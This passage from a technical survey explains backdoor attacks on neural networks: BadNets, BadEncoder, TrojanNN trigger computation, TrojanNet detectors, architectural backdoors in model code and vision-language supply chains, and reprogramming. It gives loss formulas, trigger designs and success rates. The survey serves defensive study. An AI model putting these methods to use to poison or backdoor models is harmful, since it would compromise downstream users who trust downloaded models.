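| Backdoored, × 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

The trigger lowered the honest network's accuracy by only 2.5 points, so most of the 13.3-point drop in the unamplified network comes from the backdoor. The 25% drop that Gu and colleagues report in their abstract matches the network with a multiplier of 20, whose accuracy on triggered images is 25.1 points below the honest network's. They report a 3% loss in clean accuracy, but their figures show a loss of 4.4 points relative to the honest network and 6.6 relative to the unamplified one. Beyond a multiplier of 50, clean accuracy kept falling while the gap hardly widened.

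This attack is much weaker than the stop-sign attack. Even with a multiplier of 20, the network still classified 45% of triggered signs correctly, and the attacker couldn't choose which wrong label it gave the others.

### BadEncoder: poisoning the features

BadEncoder, by Jia and colleagues, lets the attacker choose the label that triggered images receive. It attacks an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into an embedding. Users typically download an encoder, freeze it, and train a small classifier on its embeddings. The attacker fine-tunes a clean encoder to give triggered images nearly the same embedding as a picture of the target class, such as a photo of a stop sign from the internet. Any classifier that recognises the stop sign should then give triggered images the same label.

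The attacker needs this reference picture $r$ and a collection of unlabelled images $x$, but not the victim's training data. Let $e$ be the clean encoder, $e'$ the backdoored one, and $s$ a measure of similarity between embeddings. With one reference picture, the attacker minimises the sum of three terms, each averaged over the images where $x$ appears:

$$L_0 = -s\big(e'(T(x)),\, e'(r)\big), \qquad L_1 = -s\big(e'(r),\, e(r)\big), \qquad L_2 = -s\big(e'(x),\, e(x)\big)$$

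$L_0$ pulls the embeddings of triggered images towards that of the reference picture. $L_1$ keeps the reference picture's embedding close to its original value, so a classifier still recognises it. $L_2$ does the same for ordinary images, which preserves clean accuracy.

Jia and colleagues removed each term in turn to test whether the attack needed it. The full attack had an ASR of 99.73% on STL10, a dataset of everyday objects and animals. The ASR fell to 9.48% without $L_0$ and to 59.15% without $L_1$. Removing $L_2$ lowered clean accuracy from 76% to 50%. It also reduced the ASR to 9.09%, because the classifier no longer recognised the reference picture.

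The same attack worked on much larger encoders. The results below are for classifying German traffic signs:

| Encoder | Clean accuracy before / after attack (%) | ASR before / after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 | 81.84 / 82.27 | 2.79 / 98.64 |
| Google's encoder trained on ImageNet | 76.53 / 78.42 | 5.47 / 98.93 |
| CLIP, with a trained classifier | 82.36 / 82.14 | 5.37 / 99.33 |
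| CLIP, using class names only | 29.83 / 29.84 | 1.96 / 99.82 |

The "before" ASR comes from a classifier built on the clean encoder, and it varies widely between datasets. For the encoder trained on CIFAR-10, it was 37.53% on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, because the target digit was also the most common one. The attack raised the ASR on SVHN to 99.14%, a smaller improvement than the same score would be on traffic signs.

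Whether the attack works can depend on the choice of reference picture. Three pictures of trucks, each used alone, gave ASRs of 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%, because the victim's classifier recognised only one of them as a truck. Using all three together gave 99.24%, so an attacker who doesn't know which picture the classifier will recognise can use several.

Later attacks have built on this approach. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CorruptEncoder, which makes the encoder rely more on the trigger than on the background, and BadCLIP, which optimises the trigger for CLIP.

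### When the victim retrains every layer

In both the Swedish test and BadEncoder, the victim froze the layers containing the backdoor. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) introduced Latent Backdoor, which also depends on frozen layers. The attacker trains a backdoor for a class outside the model's original task, then removes that class from the output layer. The backdoor becomes active when a victim adapts the model to a task that includes the class.

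*DetectViT* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) states that backdoors in pretrained models can survive fine-tuning, but this depends heavily on which layers the victim updates. According to *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026), the attack success rate of Latent Backdoor drops from 99% to 0% when the victim fine-tunes all layers.

Jin and colleagues designed an attack for this harder case. The attacker imitates the victim by fine-tuning several copies of the model on images from a similar task, then looks for a trigger that works on all of them. Next, the attacker trains the model on both the clean task and the backdoor. Finally, the attacker suppresses the backdoor before releasing the model, and the victim's fine-tuning on clean data reactivates it.

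On RESISC, a dataset of aerial scenes, the released ResNet-50 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.01%, which rose to 87.05% after the victim fine-tuned every layer. The best of four earlier attacks reached 22.40%. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to learning the clean task and the backdoor together, which may tie the backdoor to features the victim's training preserves. Among their saved models, those more accurate on the clean task before fine-tuning tended to have a higher ASR afterwards. But joint learning is not enough by itself, because an earlier attack, Hibernated Backdoor, also learned the clean task to 68% accuracy and reached an ASR of only 12.30%.

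They also report a stricter measure that counts only images from outside the target class whose label changes to the target when the trigger appears. The two measures differed greatly on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images with just two classes, tumour and no tumour. Latent Backdoor had an ordinary ASR of 57.02% on a ResNet-50, but only 1.89% by the stricter measure.

The attacker must also guess the victim's task fairly well. On the stricter measure, an attack prepared for house numbers succeeded on 45.22% of images when the victim fine-tuned on house numbers, but on 0.04% when the victim used handwritten digits.

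Jin and colleagues ran only one test in which the victim used LoRA, with a ResNet-18. The victim updated 2.54% of the parameters, and the attack success rate was 54.98%. The backdoor can therefore survive such an update, but a single run can't establish how reliably.

### Different experiments called BadNets

Gu and colleagues use "BadNet" for any maliciously trained network, including the Swedish network that an innocent user retrained. Guo and colleagues use "BadNets" only for training from scratch and list poisoned fine-tuning as a separate baseline. In *LoRA-Patch* (2026), "BadNets" means poisoning a language model's LoRA adapter with a fixed text trigger, which involves fine-tuning but no images.

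Whether a model is trained from scratch or fine-tuned on poisoned images can affect results more than the choice of attack does. On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues' ViT had a clean accuracy of 66.90% after poisoned training from scratch and 98.52% after poisoned fine-tuning, while the attack success rate was above 97% in both cases. Calling the fine-tuned model "BadNets" would make the attack look far stealthier, when most of the difference comes from pretraining.

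## TrojanNN: computing the trigger from the victim's own neurons

BadNets and poisoned fine-tuning both need labelled images, but developers who publish a trained model often keep its training data private. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack for someone who has only the finished model. In its example, an attacker downloads a self-driving network, adds a backdoor that makes the car do a U-turn when it passes a special roadside sign, and republishes the network. This attacker can read and change every weight but has neither the training images nor the test images. Later papers usually call the attack TrojanNN.

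A TrojanNN attacker looks for a pattern that already produces a strong response somewhere inside the network, then connects that response to the target label, whereas a BadNets attacker chooses a trigger and trains the network to respond to it. *TABOR* (2019), a paper on detecting backdoors, describes the TrojanNN approach as finding a "natural trojan" in the model and strengthening it.

### From neuron to backdoor

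The attacker first chooses the trigger's shape, such as a small square or a logo, and its position. A mask $M$ records this choice, with 1 for each pixel inside the shape and 0 for each one outside it. The colours inside the shape are not yet chosen.

Next, the attacker picks a neuron, usually in one of the middle layers. Some neurons hardly react to the trigger area, whatever its colours. Liu and colleagues avoid these by choosing the neuron with the strongest connections to the layer before it. If $W_{j,k}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ in that earlier layer to neuron $k$, they pick

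$$k^* = \arg\max_k \sum_j |W_{j,k}|$$

The attacker then computes the colours that excite this neuron. Let $a_k(x)$ be the neuron's activation on an image $x$, and $v_k$ a high value that the attacker wants it to reach. For a set $K$ of one or more chosen neurons, the attacker minimises

$$C(x) = \sum_{k \in K} \big(v_k - a_k(x)\big)^2$$

by repeating the update

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta \, M \odot \nabla_x C(x)$$

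where $\eta$ is the step size and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Multiplying by $M$ cancels every change outside the trigger. The weights stay fixed, and only the pixels change. In a face recognition network, this procedure raised one neuron's activation from 0 to 107.06.

The attacker also needs images for retraining, and reconstructs them from the model in much the same way. Liu and colleagues started with an average of many faces from an unrelated public dataset. They changed its pixels until the network was almost certain that it showed a particular person, and repeated this for every person the network could recognise. For each class $c$, they minimised $(1 - f_c(x))^2$, where $f_c(x)$ is the network's confidence that image $x$ belongs to that class. The resulting images rarely looked like the person. A smoothing step removed speckle that the network might otherwise have learned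 as a feature. The backdoored network's clean accuracy was 71.4% with smoothing and 69.7% without it.

Finally, the attacker retrains the layers after the chosen neuron. Each reconstructed image appears twice, once without the trigger and with its own label, and once with the trigger and the target label. The poisoning rate is therefore 50%, but the retraining set is entirely synthetic. Retraining strengthens the path from the chosen neuron to the target label. It also weakens other connections to that label, so that the model doesn't misclassify ordinary images as the target.

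In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021), Fields, Samragh and colleagues found traces of this in backdoored networks that Liu and colleagues had released. In the face and speech networks, the average final-layer weight for the target label was clearly higher than for any other label. The target label's average had also risen in an age recognition network, but it had started so low that it didn't stand out. At least in the final layer, the weakening does not fully offset the strengthening.

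Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava (2020), in *ConFoc*, contrast TrojanNN with BadNets by its trigger, its images and its use of a pretrained model. The layers that the attacker trains differ too:

| | BadNets | TrojanNN |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The attacker chooses any pattern | The attacker chooses a shape and computes the pattern |
| Images | Real training images | Images reconstructed from the model |
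| Starting point | Usually random weights | A finished model |
| Layers trained | All | Those after the chosen neuron |

### Why the attacker needs the weights but not the data

The gradient $\nabla_x C(x)$ measures how each pixel affects the chosen neuron, and calculating it requires the network's weights. An attacker who can only submit images and read the labels cannot run the attack in this form. The original training images matter less to the attack because the trained network already contains a rule for assigning labels. The reconstructed images are examples of that rule, and retraining on them helps preserve it.

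Liu and colleagues also tried an attack without reconstructed images. They retrained the face network on public photographs of other people, all with the trigger, using a technique that makes only small weight changes to preserve what a network has learned. The new network gave the target label to 99% of triggered photographs from the public dataset, but to only 36% of triggered photographs of people the original network was trained to recognize. Its clean accuracy fell by 4.5 points. According to the researchers, the network's existing response to a familiar face outweighed the small changes. This test differs from the full attack in both its images and its training method, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of reconstruction.

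Reconstruction is also by far the slowest stage. For the face network it took 5,000 minutes on a laptop, or about three and a half days, compared with 13 minutes to compute the trigger and 218 minutes to retrain. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that they can attack a very complex model within a day. For the four other networks they timed, reconstruction took between 100 and 400 minutes.

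### Optimised and arbitrary triggers

A small example from the paper helps to explain why an optimised trigger needs less retraining. A plain logo gives a certain neuron an activation of 0.1, and an optimised version of the logo gives it 10. Retraining raises the weight from this neuron to the target label from 0.5 to 1. If the neuron feeds directly into the label's score, the increase adds

$$0.5 \times 10 = 5$$

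to the score of an image with the optimised trigger. To add as much with the plain logo, the weight would have to rise by 50. Now take an ordinary image on which the neuron's activation happens to be 0.2. The smaller weight change adds only 0.1 to the target's score, but the larger one adds 10, twice as much as the trigger itself adds. The network would then confuse ordinary images with triggered ones.

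In practice, an arbitrary logo slightly affects many neurons, so retraining would have to enlarge many weights and then repair the damage to clean accuracy, which is difficult without the original data.

The closest test of this explanation compares two neurons in the same layer of the face network. For a randomly picked neuron, the optimisation failed to raise the activation above 0, so the resulting pattern was little better than an arbitrary one. After retraining, the attack success rate was 47.4% and clean accuracy was 57.3%. For the well-connected neuron, whose activation reached 107.06, the attack success rate was 91.6% and clean accuracy was 71.7%.

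The researchers also started from an arbitrary logo and searched for neurons that responded to it. Many responded a little, but none strongly. Increasing those neurons' final-layer weights gave an ASR of 64% and a clean accuracy of 65%.

An attacker could instead optimise the trigger directly for the target label. This gave an ASR of 18.7%, against 100% for a trigger computed from an internal neuron in the same comparison. No layers come after the output, so there was nothing to retrain, and the trigger had to work on an essentially unmodified network. Such a trigger is close to a universal adversarial perturbation, and its low ASR suggests that the full attack depends heavily on retraining.

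Arbitrary triggers can also work well. BadNets uses them with great success because its attacker trains every layer on real images. In *TrojanZoo*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that a single pixel is often enough for a trigger, and that training from scratch often works better than altering a clean model. TrojanNN's trigger is therefore useful mainly because it lets an attacker with no training data succeed with limited retraining. TrojanNN fixes the trigger before retraining begins, but Pang and colleagues also found that attacks are much more effective when the trigger and the model are optimised together.

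### Results on faces, speech and other tasks

The main victim was VGG-Face, a convolutional network that recognises more than 2,000 people. The backdoor made it identify anyone as the target person when the trigger was present. Liu and colleagues measured ASR on images from the network's original dataset and from an external one. They ran the same tests on networks that recognise spoken words, estimate a person's age from a photograph, or judge whether a sentence is positive.

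| Task | Clean accuracy before / after (%) | Loss (points) | ASR, original data (%) | ASR, external data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 78.0 / 75.4 | 2.6 | 95.5 | 100 |
| Speech recognition | 99 / 96 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Age recognition | 55.8 / 55.6 | 0.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentence attitude | 79.0 / 75.5 | 3.5 | 90.8 | 88.6 |

The paper's overview attributes the lower accuracy in each pair to the unattacked network, but its detailed results show that this is the accuracy after the attack. Anyone who follows the overview and subtracts the attack's accuracy loss from the lower figure will count the loss twice.

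For faces, the original data is a harder test than the external photographs. The external photographs show people who were not in the training data, so the network has no confident prediction for the trigger to change. The ASR for sentences overstates the trigger's effect, because there are only two labels and the ASR includes sentences that were already positive. If those made up half the test set and kept their label, the trigger changed about 82% of the negative ones.

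The fifth network steered a car in a simulator, and its trigger was a roadside billboard. Without the billboard, the network's steering error was 0.018, the same as before the attack. With the billboard in view, the error rose to 0.393, and the car turned right and drove off the track.

The face results depended strongly on the trigger's size and transparency. A trigger covering 4% of the image had an ASR of 71.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 22.8 points, while one covering 10% had an ASR of 100% and did not lower it. An opaque trigger had an ASR of 98.8%, but one with 70% transparency had an ASR of 36.2%. The paper lists the trigger behind the 95.5% result as 70% transparent, which is hard to reconcile with the 36.2% figure. It was more likely 30% transparent, because a square trigger in the same tests has exactly the scores reported for 30% transparency.

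Liu and colleagues also attacked two ImageNet classifiers, VGG16 and GoogLeNet. Clean accuracy rose by 2.7 points for VGG16 and 0.3 for GoogLeNet, with ASRs of 99% and 66.4%. The researchers had added the evaluation dataset to the retraining data, so these gains don't show that the backdoored networks were better classifiers. They did this deliberately to show that an attacker could make a backdoored model look attractive to users who check it only on a public dataset.

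The backdoor partly survived further training by a victim. When the researchers retrained the last two layers of the age network to recognise gender, the trigger lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 56.0%. In a clean network retrained the same way, the trigger lowered accuracy only from 76.7% to 74.8%. As with the Swedish traffic signs in BadNets, the attacker could cause errors but could not choose which wrong label the network gave.

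### Simplified versions called "Trojan"

Later accounts often treat image reconstruction as optional. *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (2021) describes an attacker who puts the computed trigger on real training images and reconstructs images only when real ones are unavailable. Using real images avoids the slowest stage but requires data that Liu and colleagues' attacker doesn't have. A successful experiment with real images therefore can't show that someone with only a downloaded model could do the same. It may also understate the loss of clean accuracy, since real images probably preserve a network's normal behaviour better than reconstructed ones.

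Some benchmarks also drop the computed trigger. The "Trojan" attack that Iwahana and colleagues tested in 2025 uses a fixed sunflower trigger, with no chosen neuron and no reconstructed images. Like BadNets, it therefore represents an attacker who can tamper with the training data.

| Version | Trigger | Images | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Computed from a neuron | Reconstructed | The finished model |
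| *Sensitive Samples Revisited* | Computed from a neuron | Real, if available | The finished model and usually its training data |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Fixed sunflower | Real | The training data |

The sunflower version scores almost the same as BadNets. On CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, their clean accuracies are within 0.7 points of each other, and both have an ASR of at least 99.97%. This is unsurprising, because in the classification that Wu and colleagues use, BadNets and the original TrojanNN both have a visible, local trigger that is the same for every image, and they differ only in what the attacker controls. The sunflower version removes that difference, so little except the trigger picture distinguishes it from BadNets.

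"Trojan" is still a standard baseline. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors, reports a clean accuracy of 56.65% for it on Tiny ImageNet before any defence, compared with 57.03% for BadNets. Both attacks have an ASR of 100%. Researchers can study the original attack using the networks that Liu and colleagues released, as Fields and colleagues did. Those networks recognise faces, speech and ages, so their scores are not directly comparable with results on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB.

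## TrojanNet: attaching a small trigger detector to an unchanged model

TrojanNN works without the victim model's training data, but the attacker still has to retrain part of the model, which takes hours and usually reduces its accuracy somewhat. Tang and colleagues avoid both problems with TrojanNet. They train a tiny separate network to recognise triggers and attach it to a finished classifier without changing the classifier's weights.

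TrojanNet is essentially the separate-detector design that Gu and colleagues ruled out for BadNets because the user specifies the architecture in that setting. Tang and colleagues instead assume that the user buys or downloads a complete model, so the attacker can add parts to it.

### The trigger and its detector

The trigger is a patch of 4 × 4 black and white pixels that resembles a fragment of a QR code. Sixteen such pixels allow $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ patterns. Tang and colleagues use only those with five black pixels and eleven white ones:

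$$\binom{16}{5} = \frac{16!}{5!\,11!} = 4{,}368$$

Each pattern can activate a different target label. The patch covers 1.6% of a 32 × 32 traffic sign image, but less than 0.02% of a 299 × 299 ImageNet photograph.

The detector receives only the 16 pixels at one preset position, so it can be very small. It has four layers of eight neurons, followed by one output neuron for each of the 4,368 triggers. When the patch is a trigger, the matching output should be 1 and the others 0. For any other patch, all the outputs should be 0. The output neurons use a sigmoid function, which gives each its own value between 0 and 1. An ordinary classifier's outputs could not all be 0, because they are probabilities that add up to 1.

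Tang and colleagues train the detector on the triggers and on "noisy" inputs, for which the correct output is all zeros. The noisy inputs include the other black-and-white patterns and random patches of ImageNet photographs. Training starts with triggers alone and gradually increases the share of noisy inputs, which worked faster than a constant mix. The noisy inputs prevent false alarms and are also meant to help hide the detector from defences that trace gradients.

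The finished detector recognised every trigger. To test it on ordinary images, the researchers took random patches from five datasets and counted the detector as correct on a patch only if every output stayed below 0.0001. It was correct on 99.98% of GTSRB patches and 99.85% of ImageNet patches, and its accuracy on the other three datasets fell in between.

To attach the detector, the attacker assigns one pattern to each chosen target label and deletes the unused output neurons. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 target labels, the detector then has 9,352 weights and biases, compared with about 138 million in VGG16, a common convolutional network. The detector doesn't depend on the victim model's internals, so Tang and colleagues expect it to work with most neural networks, though the victim models in their image experiments were all convolutional networks.

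### Merging the two outputs

Let $y_v$ be the victim's list of class probabilities and $y_d$ the detector's outputs, with a zero for every label that has no trigger. The simplest way to merge them is a weighted sum, $\alpha y_d + (1-\alpha) y_v$. Tang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.7, so that a recognised trigger outweighs the victim's prediction. On a clean image, however, the merged outputs would add up to only 0.3, which might make the model look less credible. They therefore divide the sum by a "temperature" of 0.1 and apply the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities:

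$$y = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{0.7\,y_d + 0.3\,y_v}{0.1}\right) = \mathrm{softmax}(7y_d + 3y_v), \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax preserves the order of its inputs, so when the detector outputs only zeros, the merged model predicts the same label as the victim model. When the detector recognises a trigger with full confidence, the target label scores at least 7 before the softmax and every other label at most 3, so the merged model predicts the target label regardless of the victim model's confidence.

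The label on a clean image stays the same, but the confidence changes. Tang and colleagues do not report by how much, so the figures below are a calculation from their formula and not experimental results. Suppose the victim gives its top class a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other classes. On a clean image, the merged confidence in the top class is

$$\frac{e^{2.7}}{e^{2.7} + 9e^{0.033}} \approx 0.62 \quad \text{with 10 classes}, \qquad \frac{e^{2.7}}{e^{2.7} + 999e^{0.0003}} \approx 0.015 \quad \text{with 1,000}$$

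The same calculation for an image with a trigger, where the target is not the victim's top class, adds 7 to the target's score:

| Number of classes | Victim alone, top class | Merged model, top class on a clean image | Merged model, target class on a triggered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.015 | 0.52 |

With 1,000 classes, the many small terms in the denominator add up to far more than the top class's term. Even if the victim model gave the top class a probability of 1, the merged confidence on a clean image would be only about 0.02. The temperature therefore fails to keep a large classifier's probabilities credible. A user who checked only whether the top label was correct would miss this, but one who looked at the probabilities would see that an accurate ImageNet classifier was never more than 2% confident on ordinary photographs.

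By the same formula, a false alarm with detector output $d$ for some label changes the prediction only if $7d$ is more than three times the gap between the victim's probabilities for its top label and for that label. An output of 0.0001 could change the prediction only if the gap were smaller than about 0.0002, so almost every error requires a much larger false alarm.

### Comparison with BadNets and TrojanNN

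Tang and colleagues compared the three attacks on GTSRB and on two face recognition datasets, YouTube Aligned Face and PubFig. They gave BadNets and TrojanNN one target label each, while TrojanNet targeted every label in the dataset.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before attack (%) | BadNets: loss (points) / ASR (%) | TrojanNN: loss / ASR | TrojanNet: loss / ASR | Labels TrojanNet targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
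| GTSRB | 97.0 | 0.3 / 97.4 | 0.16 / 100 | 0.0 / 100 | 43 |
| YouTube Aligned Face | 98.2 | 0.6 / 97.2 | 0.4 / 99.7 | 0.0 / 100 | 1,283 |
| PubFig | 87.9 | 3.4 / 98.4 | 1.4 / 99.5 | 0.1 / 100 | 83 |
| ImageNet | 93.7 | not run | not run | 0.1 / 100 | 1,000 |

On GTSRB the differences in clean accuracy are tiny. A loss of 0.3 points is about 38 of the 12,630 test images, which could easily be chance. The gap is clearer on PubFig, where BadNets lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points. The researchers ran no baselines on ImageNet because retraining would have taken too long. The 93.7% accuracy on ImageNet probably counts an image as correct when the right label is among the model's five best guesses, since Inception-v3, one of their two ImageNet models, usually gets that score on this measure.

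TrojanNet's ASR of 100% follows almost directly from its design. When the detector recognises every trigger with full confidence, the merge formula guarantees the target label, so the experiment mainly confirms that the parts work together. The paper's text reports no accuracy loss on any of the four datasets, but its results table lists losses of 0.1 points for PubFig and ImageNet. These small losses also make sense, because those are the image datasets on which the detector most often failed to output zeros, with failure rates of 0.12% and 0.15%.

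The BadNets baseline fine-tunes a pretrained model, whereas Gu and colleagues mostly trained from scratch. The TrojanNN baseline uses real training images, which lets it skip the original attack's slow reconstruction stage. Even so, planting one backdoor with either method took several hours to several days, about 10% of the victim model's original training time. Attaching a TrojanNet detector took a few seconds.

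Pang and colleagues tested TrojanNet independently in their benchmark, where it is called ESB. With an opaque 3 × 3 trigger, it had an ASR of 100% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the highest of the eight attacks they compared. When the trigger was 80% transparent, the ASR fell to 10.3% on CIFAR-10 and 1.0% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, which is about what a model with no backdoor would score. BadNets still reached 72.4% and 64.5%. TrojanNet's detector has to recognise the trigger precisely, and blending the trigger with the picture changes the trigger's pixel values.

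When attacks with the opaque trigger succeeded, the average confidence in the target label was only 0.50, compared with at least 0.97 for the other attacks. Tang and colleagues' formula would give about 0.98 with ten classes, so the benchmark's version probably merges the outputs differently.

Tang and colleagues also found that TrojanNet and BadNets both worked well only when the trigger was near its preset position, and that moving the BadNets trigger on PubFig could reduce its ASR from 98.4% to 0%. They partly solved this problem for TrojanNet by adding another small convolutional network, which finds the trigger in the image and passes it to the detector. The attack then worked over a much larger area, but the attacker had to hide the extra network too. Without that network, a sticker on a real traffic sign would have to line up with 16 particular pixels in the camera's image, which is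 much harder than sticking a Post-it note on a stop sign.

### Several target labels in one model

TrojanNet's clearest advantage is the number of backdoors it can add. The researchers gave BadNets up to eight target labels, each with its own trigger, and measured how well it coped:

| Target labels | GTSRB: BadNets loss (points) / ASR (%) | PubFig: BadNets loss (points) / ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
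| 1 | 0.3 / 97.4 | 3.4 / 98.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 / 96.5 | 4.4 / 87.9 |
| 4 | 1.0 / 67.8 | 4.7 / 76.2 |
| 8 | 2.4 / 52.3 | 5.9 / 57.1 |

TrojanNet kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% throughout. Adding a target label requires only another output neuron in the detector and doesn't change the victim model's weights. On ImageNet, TrojanNet covered all 1,000 labels, and Tang and colleagues believed it was the first attack to do so with an ASR of 100%.

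However, the test probably exaggerates the weakness of BadNets. For each target label, Tang and colleagues added poisoned copies equal to 20% of the original training set, so with eight labels about 62% of the training data was poisoned. They suggest that the amount of poisoned data caused the drop, but they didn't try smaller amounts. Gu and colleagues had already made all ten digit classes into targets in their all-to-all attack, with an error below 1% on triggered images. They used a single trigger and a much easier dataset, so their result doesn't contradict the table, but it shows that poisoning can produce more than one target label.

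### The extra network as a giveaway

The main objection to TrojanNet is that the attacker has to change the architecture. If users build the network from their own code and load only the downloaded weights, the network won't include the detector, so it won't have the backdoor. Pang and colleagues point out that checking the model's specification can expose attacks of this kind. A diagram of the network would show a second path from the image to the output, with a merge layer that no standard classifier contains.

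BadNets leaves no such trace, because it keeps the user's architecture. TrojanNet's higher scores in the comparison therefore partly reflect its attacker's greater access.

The strength of this objection depends on whether users inspect the architecture. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, observe that people commonly load models from public hubs, copy the code that defines them from GitHub, or download the weights and architecture together, and seldom edit the architecture afterwards. A discrepancy also doesn't prove that someone has tampered with the model, because legitimate copies vary. The version of ResNet-18 on one popular hub, for example, differs slightly from the original.

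Langford and colleagues also tested whether people could find a backdoor in a model's code. Eleven computer science students, about half of them doctoral candidates, had two minutes per architecture and knew that it might contain a backdoor. They found the backdoor in 37% of the 30 cases that had one and suspected harmless code in 40% of the 25 cases that didn't. The researchers call these results anecdotal because the sample is so small. They had also designed the backdoors to be hard to spot, in some cases by using foreign letters that look identical to Latin ones. A whole extra network should be easier to notice, so reviewers would probably catch TrojanNet more than 37% of the time.

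Automated scanners can search far more models than people can. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, describes a scanner that examined 4.47 million model versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It flagged about 352,000 issues of all kinds in 51,700 models, and some of the issues looked like architectural backdoors. No public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger these, so the survey treats them as suspicious, not as confirmed attacks.

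### An unrelated attack with the same name

Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, also use the name TrojanNet, but their method has no image trigger and no added detector. They hide a second network in the weights of the first. A secret key determines how to shuffle the weights, and the shuffled network performs a different task. During training, the same weights $w$ have to work in both orders:

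$$L = L_{\text{public}}(w) + L_{\text{secret}}(w_\pi)$$

where $w_\pi$ is the shuffled version. One ResNet-50 learned CIFAR-10 in the normal order and GTSRB in the shuffled order, with accuracies of 94.00% and 97.41%. Networks trained on only one of these tasks scored 94.45% and 97.61%. The researchers have in mind an industrial spy who smuggles a company's private model out inside a public one. They prove that deciding whether any shuffle reveals a working secret network is NP-complete, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

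The shared name has caused confusion. Childress and colleagues seem to combine the two methods when they cite this work for a TrojanNet activated by a "tiny pixel key". The 2020 review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* describes the key as a kind of trigger, but explains that it rearranges the weights, perhaps through malicious software on the user's computer. Success rates for the weight-rearranging attack would therefore not be comparable with those in the tables above.

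### Backdoors that survive retraining

The detector in Tang and colleagues' attack has weights of its own. If a user keeps the altered architecture but resets all its weights and trains from scratch, the detector no longer recognises anything. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, removed this weakness by building a detector out of fixed operations with nothing to learn. For a picture $x$ with pixel values from −1 to 1, it computes

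$$A = \mathrm{avgpool}\big(e^{\beta x} - \delta\big)^{a} \cdot \mathrm{avgpool}\big(e^{-\beta x} - \delta\big)^{a}$$

where $\beta$, $\delta$ and $a$ are constants and avgpool averages over small regions. The left-hand factor is large where there are white pixels and the right-hand one where there are black pixels. Their product is large only where both occur close together, as in the 3 × 3 checkerboard that serves as the trigger. The attacker adds this signal to the network's internal features, where it drowns out the picture.

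On CIFAR-10, the trigger reduced accuracy from 80.2% to 10.0%, about as much as BadNets did. When the researchers reset the weights and retrained both networks to recognise celebrities, the BadNets backdoor disappeared, as expected, but the architectural one still reduced accuracy to chance. Its attacker cannot choose the target label, though. One retrained network classified every triggered face as Will Smith, which the attacker could not have predicted.

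Langford and colleagues overcame that limit with detectors made from logic gates, which can respond to any chosen pattern and force a chosen label. They built twelve types and tested them on CIFAR-10. All reached an ASR of 100% without reducing clean accuracy, and the median type made the model 5.4% slower. An attacker can add these detectors before training or, as with TrojanNet, to a trained model. In a trained ResNet-18, precise detectors left the accuracy of 92.96% unchanged, while less precise ones lowered it by up to 2.2 points.

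Other researchers have extended the idea. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) replaces the fixed trigger with a network that generates a different trigger for each image. *BadScan* (2024) attacks VMamba, a newer type of image model that lacks the pooling layer in which Bober-Irizar and colleagues hid their detector. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes an attack on systems that process several users' requests together, which lets the attacker read or change other users' results.

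Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, apply the approach to models that combine images and text, including CLIP. Their trigger is a piece of text. When it appears, the altered model adds a fixed vector $s$ to its internal representation $\phi(x)$:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = \phi(x) + s\,T(x)$$

Here $T(x)$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. To find $s$, the attacker runs the model on prompts with and without some concept, such as violence or a particular brand, and takes the difference between the average representations. As in TrojanNet, the addition is zero on ordinary inputs. When the trigger is present, the addition pushes the model towards the concept instead of overwriting its final answer.

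## Reprogramming: leaving the model frozen and training what surrounds it

TrojanNet leaves the victim model's weights unchanged but adds a second network beside it. Reprogramming also keeps the model frozen, and changes only the model's inputs and how its outputs are used. A user can add a learned pattern of pixels to every image, translate the model's labels into new ones, or put a small trainable layer on top. These are mostly legitimate techniques for adapting a large model to a new task with little compute. They become a backdoor attack when someone trains the added parts on poisoned data.

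### A border of pixels that gives a model a new task

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, took networks that classify ImageNet photographs and made them read handwritten digits without changing a single weight. They placed each small digit image in the middle of a full-size input and filled the space around it with a learned coloured border, which they call an adversarial program. The border is the same for every digit:

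$$P = \tanh(W \odot M), \qquad X_{\text{adv}} = \tilde{X} + P$$

$W$ contains the numbers to be learned, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The mask $M$ is 0 where the digit goes and 1 everywhere else, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, the range of the network's normal inputs. $\tilde{X}$ is the digit on an otherwise empty full-size canvas. For an input of 299 × 299 pixels, the border has about 265,000 adjustable numbers.

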